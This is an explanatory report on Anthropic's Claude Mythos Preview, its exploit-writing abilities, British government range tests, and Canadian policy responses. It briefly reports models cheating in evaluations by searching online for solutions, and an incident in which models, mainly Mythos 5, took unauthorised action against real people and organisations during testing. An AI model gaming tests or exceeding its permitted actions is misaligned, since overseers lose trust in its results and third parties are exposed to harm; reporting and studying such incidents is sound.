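# How Canada, India and Europe responded to Claude Mythos Preview

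## What was Claude Mythos Preview, and why did it worry governments?

Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to release to the public. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find security flaws in a program and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, most of them American, so that they could fix their software before other developers built similarly capable models. Governments elsewhere had to prepare for such tools, though most could not examine the model themselves. Over the following months, responses from ministers, cyber agencies and bank supervisors in Canada, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom ranged from talks with Anthropic to warnings and demands to banks.

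### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make a computer do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that an attacker needs both, because someone who knows that a program mishandles memory must still find the exact inputs that crash it or make it run the attacker's code. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines where it has been installed.

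A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so the maker has had "zero days" to deal with it. Once a patch is out, the vulnerability becomes an N-day. N-days remain dangerous because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work back from the changes to the flaw.

Modern systems have several layers of defence, and one flaw is often not enough to get through them, so attackers chain exploits together. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), part of the Spanish central bank's spring stability report, gives an example in which one exploit gets the attacker into a system, another raises the attacker's access rights and a third steals the data.

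### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, claimed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

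The technical account published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, is more measured about these cases. In it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux exploits started from an account on the machine.

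Mythos Preview differed most from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in writing exploits. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Almost all the successes in a formal version of this test relied on the same two bugs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, but Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models without them. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. This result may be more troubling for governments, because a shortage of expertise had until then limited the number of capable attackers.

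Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that others could later confirm it had possessed them. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, but Anthropic had hired them. Banco de España warned that nobody had fully and independently validated the model's abilities and that the announcement might partly be commercial positioning. The outside assessments that exist support the main claim. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones, and Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, concluded that it was a major advance in exploit development.

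Anthropic explained in the *System Card* that it withheld the model because the skills that help a defender find and repair flaws would help an attacker just as much if anyone could use them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later wrote that the model's ability to assemble complete attack chains had concerned Anthropic most. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic stated in a footnote to the *System Card* that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary and planned to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

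### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners joined at launch. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and JPMorganChase, the only bank. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to roughly 50.

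Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block risky requests, because defenders have legitimate reasons to write exploits. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. In its April announcement, Anthropic mentioned continuing discussions with US officials and offered help to "local, state, and federal representatives". It said only that other governments also had an essential role. Banco de España objected to this imbalance, arguing that because the risk was global, firms outside the United States needed access to Glasswing or something like it.

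Anthropic reported in an update, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The overall total comes from Anthropic and its partners, who could not yet publish most of the findings without helping attackers.

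In a separate Anthropic scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or about one in seven. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

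On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

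Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, along with the Fable models, which add safeguards for general use. The first Fable model came out on 9 June, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anyone can now use a Fable model, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations vetted through the company's verification programmes can use the Mythos models. Access to Mythos 5 stopped for a time after a US export order in June.

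### From faster discovery to systemic risk

Banks share operating systems, cloud services, and networks for payments and data, so a better tool for finding software flaws could lead to a financial crisis and not only more break-ins. In *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks*, published on 7 May 2026, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff argued that advanced models make attackers more likely to find and target weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time. Several institutions could become unable to make payments at once, and customers and lenders could lose confidence in others that the attack had not touched. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note of 30 June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) likewise saw the main danger in the scale of attacks across shared technologies, much more than in new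 types of attack.

Patch cycles make the problem worse. Many organisations install updates on a schedule, and software makers often publish them that way too. Microsoft, for instance, ships most security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. These schedules are reasonable as long as attackers need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

In a hypothetical example, a bank installs patches every 30 days, and a supplier publishes a patch just after one of these rounds, leaving the bank unprotected until day 30. If an exploit takes 20 days to appear, attackers have 10 days to use it against the bank. If it takes one day, they have 29.

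That is the worst timing. If patches come out at random points in the cycle, the bank is exposed for an average of (30 − *t*)² ÷ 60 days, where *t* is the number of days it takes to develop the exploit. The average is 14 days for the fast exploit and less than two days for the slow one, because the bank has usually installed the patch before the slow exploit exists. Now suppose 100 banks run the same software and their patching days are spread evenly over the 30 days.

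| Illustration: patching every 30 days | Exploit takes 20 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Longest exposure of one bank | 10 days | 29 days |
| Average exposure of one bank | 1.7 days | 14 days |
| Banks out of 100 still unpatched when the exploit appears | 33 | 97 |

One exploit works against every bank that has not yet patched, so the last row matters most for the financial system. Patching more often, every seven days, would limit each bank's exposure to the one-day exploit to six days at most, but about 86 of the 100 banks would still be vulnerable when it appeared. No patching schedule protects against a zero-day, because there is no patch to install. The IMF's advice therefore emphasizes containing intrusions and recovering from them.

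Real exploit times have shortened, as in the illustration. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 8 June, cites two earlier benchmarks: the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day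 11.

These results came from laboratory conditions. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, outside the browser and without its other protections, and a criminal would still have to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. The IMF gave two more reasons the risk was limited for now, though it expected neither to last long. Few people yet had access to such models, and the financial industry's specialised, closed software is harder to attack than open-source code. Banco de España was calmer. It saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat, and reasoned that a run on funding would require severe, prolonged and simultaneous attacks on many banks or on their common suppliers. The two institutions differed mainly in tone, since both treated the months before such tools spread as the time to prepare.

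### The warning to bank chiefs in Washington

On Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

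The warning carried weight partly because of who attended the meeting. Regulators class every bank there as systemically important, meaning its failure could endanger others. Powell's presence also mattered because the Trump administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took his attendance as a sign that the concern was about financial stability and unrelated to that dispute.

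Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said there that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out". Anthropic's *System Card*, however, had presented the restriction as the company's own decision, based on its own tests. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* credits Bessent, the Treasury secretary, with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach to AI in the months that followed.

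News of the meeting spread abroad within days. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April to discuss Mythos. The Bank of England was preparing to question the heads of British banks and insurers.

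## How dangerous did government tests show it to be?

When bank supervisors in Ottawa and London began calling meetings, nearly everything they could read about Claude Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, had early access to the model and published its own results the same month. In these tests, Mythos Preview took over a small, poorly defended company network without human help, though in fewer than half of its attempts.

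### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and by April 2026 it was using two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The model passes only if it produces the string. The tasks come in four levels of difficulty. AISI's July post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst. The expert level typically requires ten or more years of experience in the field.

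Each of these tasks isolates one skill, whereas a real attack on an organisation may involve dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, simulated networks containing a chain of weaknesses. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. A second range, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment in places like power plants and factories.

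To compare models, AISI gave them the same tasks, ran each task several times and averaged the results. It also capped the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because a model that can work for longer usually gets further. The cap was 2.5 million tokens for the two easier levels of capture-the-flag task, 50 million for the two harder levels and up to 100 million for the ranges. Even with the largest budget, AISI put the cost of a full range run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions, so staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing scores, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

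### The April results

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On easier tasks it had little or no lead. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports scores of about 95% and 85% on the two lowest levels, which put it in the same top group as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The expert figure is probably based on few tasks, since a 70-task version of the suite that AISI used in July had only eight at that level.

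The models differed more clearly on the ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for much of this difference, since the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower test. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack that equipment. Its scores were still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with a larger token budget.

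Several features of the ranges made them easier than real targets. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that, once inside, Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could successfully attack well-defended ones. Large banks have the security teams and monitoring tools that the ranges lacked, so the April results applied more directly to small firms, including some of the banks' suppliers.

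The evaluation also did little to test Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in the world's operating systems and browsers, because AISI had built the weaknesses in its ranges itself.

### The May retest and the doubling time

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Anthropic had already rolled out the improved version to partners. An official relying on the April scores would have underestimated the model those partners had.

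The rise from three to six successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Two equally skilled versions, each completing the range 45% of the time, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because earlier models had never finished it.

In the same post AISI reconsidered how fast these abilities were growing. It measures them by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model can complete with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

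Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that followed within weeks, then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Its tasks had become too easy to measure the models fully. Only six took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not determine how long a task had to be before the model would start to fail. The human times were also uncertain, because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

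The estimate from before Mythos Preview is more robust. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from data on software tasks collected by the research non-profit METR. But the estimate depends on how much computing power the testers allow, and AISI had capped each task at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer, raised the cap to 50 million and found that the trend for models of the past year became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at AISI's original cap, so the estimate of 4.7 months was probably too optimistic for defenders.

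### How later models overtook it

By July, completing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in a joint assessment with AISI that four publicly released closed models had done it. Closed models run only on systems their developers control. The most capable American models now completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

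The assessment focused on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's result in April, and completed the range once. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Completed The Last Ones, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 |
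| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 |
| July | Best publicly released closed model | 7 |

Downloadable models matter because their developers cannot monitor users, withdraw access or keep safeguards in place. Before the test of Kimi K3, AISI had estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not assume that they would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that quickly, but if they did, models of that level would become available to anyone sometime between late August and late November 2026.

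AISI's most recent results, published on 1 December, come from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and a model has to find its own route through it because the designers did not plant one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

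The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model ran without its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even so, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

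AISI plans to test other companies' models later, so the Zero Energy results can't yet be compared directly with Anthropic's, but they suggest that the April scores are out of date. Anthropic had reported a smaller gain from its own next model, describing Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. AISI depends on developers for early access, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

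Testing itself also created risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which models, mainly Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, though investigators found no resulting harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers similar incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger?

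Some critics thought in April that the alarm was overblown. They recalled 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release. Others suspected a marketing campaign, or thought that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer the model widely. The Decoder, which collected these objections, called them speculation. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites an analysis by the technology site Tom's Hardware, which found that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of severe flaws from fewer than 200 reports that people had reviewed.

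That complaint was fair when Tom's Hardware made it, but the evidence has since improved. By late May, reviewers of Anthropic's open-source scan had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws. The model had overrated the severity of many others, so its raw totals overstate the number of dangerous ones. The Glasswing partners' larger count was even less certain. Logan Graham, who leads the company's red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) around Glasswing, described the partners' finds as "estimated".

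AISI's results weaken LeCun's argument, at least for long attacks. In April no other model AISI had tested, cheap or expensive, could complete The Last Ones. But Anthropic's lead was short. On 13 May the security expert Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was comparable and that anyone could use it. He also pointed to a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well at finding flaws when the user gave it more help. A skilled attacker can supply that help, but part of the worry about Mythos Preview was that people without such skills could get a working attack simply by asking.

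Once rivals arrived, there was less reason to treat Mythos Preview as unique, and perhaps less reason to restrict one company's product while a similar one was on general sale. But their arrival is poor evidence that the models' cyber ability was harmless. In July AISI still ranked the jumps in cyber ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen since it began testing.

A private trial by XBOW, a security firm that tests systems by attacking them, had more mixed results. XBOW had ten experts examine Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance". The Decoder reported that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. It was weaker at tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. Anthropic had said the model could cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving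 GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. This supports part of the sceptics' case, because a criminal choosing tools by price might not have picked Mythos Preview even if it had been on sale.

The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to settle. Models of similar or greater ability have been on general release since the spring, but with safeguards that government testers switched off when testing them. Those models' record since release therefore cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April without such safeguards.

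Quinn mainly doubted whether Mythos Preview could do much against a well-defended target. No published government test has resolved that doubt, though it has shrunk for later models. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, and the Zero Energy results in December suggested the same. AISI promised in April to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy, despite its tougher controls, still had no defenders trying to remove the intruder.

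## What came of Canada's talks with Anthropic?

Seven weeks after Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic executives, the federal government confirmed that it had access to Claude Mythos Preview through its cyber security agency. The agency also gave organisations across the country non-binding advice on preparing for such models. By early December 2026 the government had apparently published nothing about what it found with the model.

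### The April meetings

Solomon told reporters on Monday 13 April that officials from his department would meet Anthropic that evening and that he would meet its senior leadership the next day. He said, "Our No. 1 goal is to protect Canadians, Canadian data and our institutions" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic*). The Bank of Canada had discussed the model with the major banks the previous Friday.

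After his own meeting, Solomon backed Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (Global News, 2026) quotes a statement from his office that called working with defenders first "the responsible path", because it gave the people who protect critical systems a head start. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knew, no Canadian department or company was on the access list yet (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says*). Canadians could still benefit indirectly, since they use software from Microsoft, Apple, Google and other companies that were using the model to look for flaws.

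Solomon told the two reporters that he had left the meeting confident in the "robust safety measures here in government", and that he had been just as confident going in. He attributed his confidence to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Cyber Centre is part of the intelligence agency CSE and helps defend federal networks.

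He offered no test results, and the only government results public at the time were British. Those were consistent with his view but could not confirm it, because they did not show how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

Solomon would not say whether he had asked Anthropic for access. He also declined to give other details of their discussions about Mythos or Project Glasswing.

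He was more open about the meeting's other subject, which was when Anthropic reports users to the authorities. This had become a political issue in Canada after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had known about messages the shooter exchanged with ChatGPT but decided not to report them immediately, and the Canadian government then called in the major AI companies. Anthropic's executives explained to Solomon how the company handles safety and when it would refer a user's behaviour to the authorities.

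### The critics

The Conservative industry critic, Raquel Dancho, responded to Solomon the next day. She welcomed his attention to the threat but said Canada lacked up-to-date laws for the risks of new AI models (Osman, 2026, *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic's Mythos, says Conservative industry critic*). She called the previous Liberal government's attempts to regulate AI, which never got through Parliament, a "disaster". The government had not yet released its AI strategy, and a bill to update the country's cybersecurity law was still in the Senate.

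Dancho's complaint covers two problems that call for different laws. Jason Millar, who holds a research chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI at the University of Ottawa, discussed Mythos that month on The Law Bytes Podcast (2026) and stressed the need to distinguish AI security from AI safety. In common usage, AI security concerns deliberate attacks on AI systems or with their help. AI safety is broader and includes whether a company should build or release a model at all, given the harm it might do.

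The distinction matters for judging Solomon's answer to a question about a hacking threat, in which he pointed to "safety measures" and to the AI Safety Institute as well as the Cyber Centre. A country could patch all its computers and still have no say in what a company in San Francisco releases. A cybersecurity law can make Canadian telephone companies or banks improve their defences, but a Canadian AI law would have a much harder time governing a model that an American company develops in the United States and does not sell in Canada.

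Other critics objected to a private company making the decision. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security blog Schneier on Security, argued that how to release such models is "more than one company’s responsibility". It expected regulation eventually, but only after long consultation. Until then, it called for measures that did not require putting the model on general sale: independent audits coordinated between countries, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

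Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist often called a "godfather" of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Mythos showed how AI was concentrating power. But he also gave a reason for keeping such models closed, warning that downloadable models stripped of their safeguards could be more dangerous than a system like Mythos.

Solomon's defence of Anthropic deals with part of this criticism. If the choice in April was between a general and a restricted release, the restricted one was safer, and Bengio's warning supports that. But the case for a head start does not justify letting Anthropic alone choose who gets it, which was awkward for a government that was not on the list.

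### Access through the Cyber Centre

On 2 June Solomon told reporters after a cabinet meeting that the government had joined Project Glasswing and now had access to Mythos through the Cyber Centre. He called this a very important step towards protecting Canadian institutions, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Anthropic had announced earlier that day that it was expanding the programme, and the new members included government bodies.

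The April talks may have helped Canada get access sooner, but neither side has published anything that shows they did. Solomon never said whether he had asked for access, and Canada received it in the same round as many others. Anthropic had planned a wider programme in any case.

The government also kept the other Canadian participants secret. Reevely and Osman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* that Solomon would not name any and that Anthropic had not answered questions about them. Anthropic had announced only the new members' sectors, so Canadian hospitals and utilities could not tell whether anyone had used the model to check the systems they relied on.

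Canada's head start was short, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after Solomon's announcement. Soon after, a US directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was an example of the dependence on foreign technology that Prime Minister Mark Carney also warned about.

### What the Cyber Centre advised

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance document, *Frontier artificial intelligence*, was online by late June. It names Mythos as a recent example of a model that exceeded expectations, with "unprecedented capabilities" in finding flaws, writing zero-day exploits and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The document contains no test results from the Cyber Centre itself. It quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as evidence on attacks against industrial systems, where the British agency had found AI models much weaker but starting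 to make progress.

The guidance asks organisations to assume that attackers of every skill level may have such tools, and that exploits may appear faster than software makers can publish patches or customers can install them. Its main recommendations are to:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, and divide internal networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, starting with the most valuable systems
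- check for patches daily, and spend less time testing them before installation
- require login methods that a fake website cannot capture
- watch for unusual behaviour on the network, since tools that look for the signatures of known attacks will miss new ones
- make every user, device and AI agent prove its right to access a system each time
- use AI tools for defence.

Patching daily instead of monthly would leave systems exposed for much less time, but organisations test patches first because a faulty one can bring down the system it was meant to protect. The Cyber Centre explicitly asks organisations to accept more of that risk.

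Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants, receive a starker warning that they may have to run for long periods cut off from the internet and other outside networks, or keep running while an intruder is still inside their systems.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning to business and government leaders. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rajiv Gupta, the head of the Cyber Centre, signed for Canada. The agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They did not name Mythos or any other model.

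Their statement treats cyber risk as a matter for boards and chief executives, who should make sure that defences work in a real incident. It lists five actions: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing the response to a breach. The agencies acknowledged that "these actions are not new", but they thought organisations now had little time left to take them.

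On 24 June, the Cyber Centre followed with its own statement, warning that defenders who used to have days or weeks to react may sometimes have only hours, because AI speeds up finding flaws and exploiting them (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026). It repeated most of the earlier advice and added that organisations should collect activity logs in one place and give staff clear rules on using AI tools. It also urged organisations, especially those in government and critical infrastructure, to report suspected incidents as soon as possible.

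None of these three documents is binding, though companies may have duties under other laws. The Cyber Centre writes that organisations "should" act. The Five Eyes agencies sometimes write "must", but they set no deadlines or penalties.

Voluntary services also reach a limited number of organisations. Both Cyber Centre documents recommend its standalone alert service, the National Cyber Threat Notification System. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) reports that 1,363 organisations subscribe to the service and that they received over 97,000 alerts in the year to March 2026.

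The government has been stricter with its own departments. By the end of November the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration, had issued a Security Policy Implementation Notice on cyber security readiness in what its title calls the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Era". Such notices set out requirements under the government's security policies. An earlier notice, the Government of Canada's *Improving GC Cyber Security Health* (2024), applied to federal information systems and called on departments to "aggressively remediate" flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. These notices do not apply to private companies.

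### No published findings

The statement of 24 June mentions Project Glasswing once, as an example of the Cyber Centre's work with industry. It does not say which systems the Cyber Centre had examined with Mythos, how many flaws it had found or whether anyone had fixed them. CSE's annual report could not include these details, because it covers the year that ended on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced the model.

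More is known about the United States, mostly because officials and politicians spoke publicly. On 23 June a US official disclosed that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June: that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed this second-hand claim to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment, and he did not explain what counted as breaking in.

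A cyber agency has good reason to keep quiet about unpatched flaws, as Anthropic and its other partners did. Publishing a total count, or the share of flaws already fixed, would reveal much less than describing the flaws, and Anthropic published figures of that kind in May. Without similar figures for federal systems, Canadians cannot judge whether access to Mythos made those systems safer.

### The AI strategy and the bills

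Carney launched the national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June, two days after Solomon confirmed access to Mythos. The timing was a coincidence, since the strategy was already overdue when Anthropic announced the model. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists stronger national AI safety capabilities and better security for government systems among the strategy's aims.

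The commitment most relevant to frontier models is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The money is for tracking emerging risks, doing technical research and publishing transparent evaluations of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The strategy also proposes a certification programme to help Canadians recognise trustworthy AI products. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the strategy supports work on technical standards and watermarks for AI-generated content.

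Funding alone does not give Canada's institute a right to examine a model before release. It could still depend on developers for early access, as Britain's more experienced institute does.

The strategy did little to answer Dancho's complaint about missing laws. The Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University in Toronto, pointed out that the strategy has no timetable for legislation and does not mention liability laws, which could make developers pay for harm their models cause.

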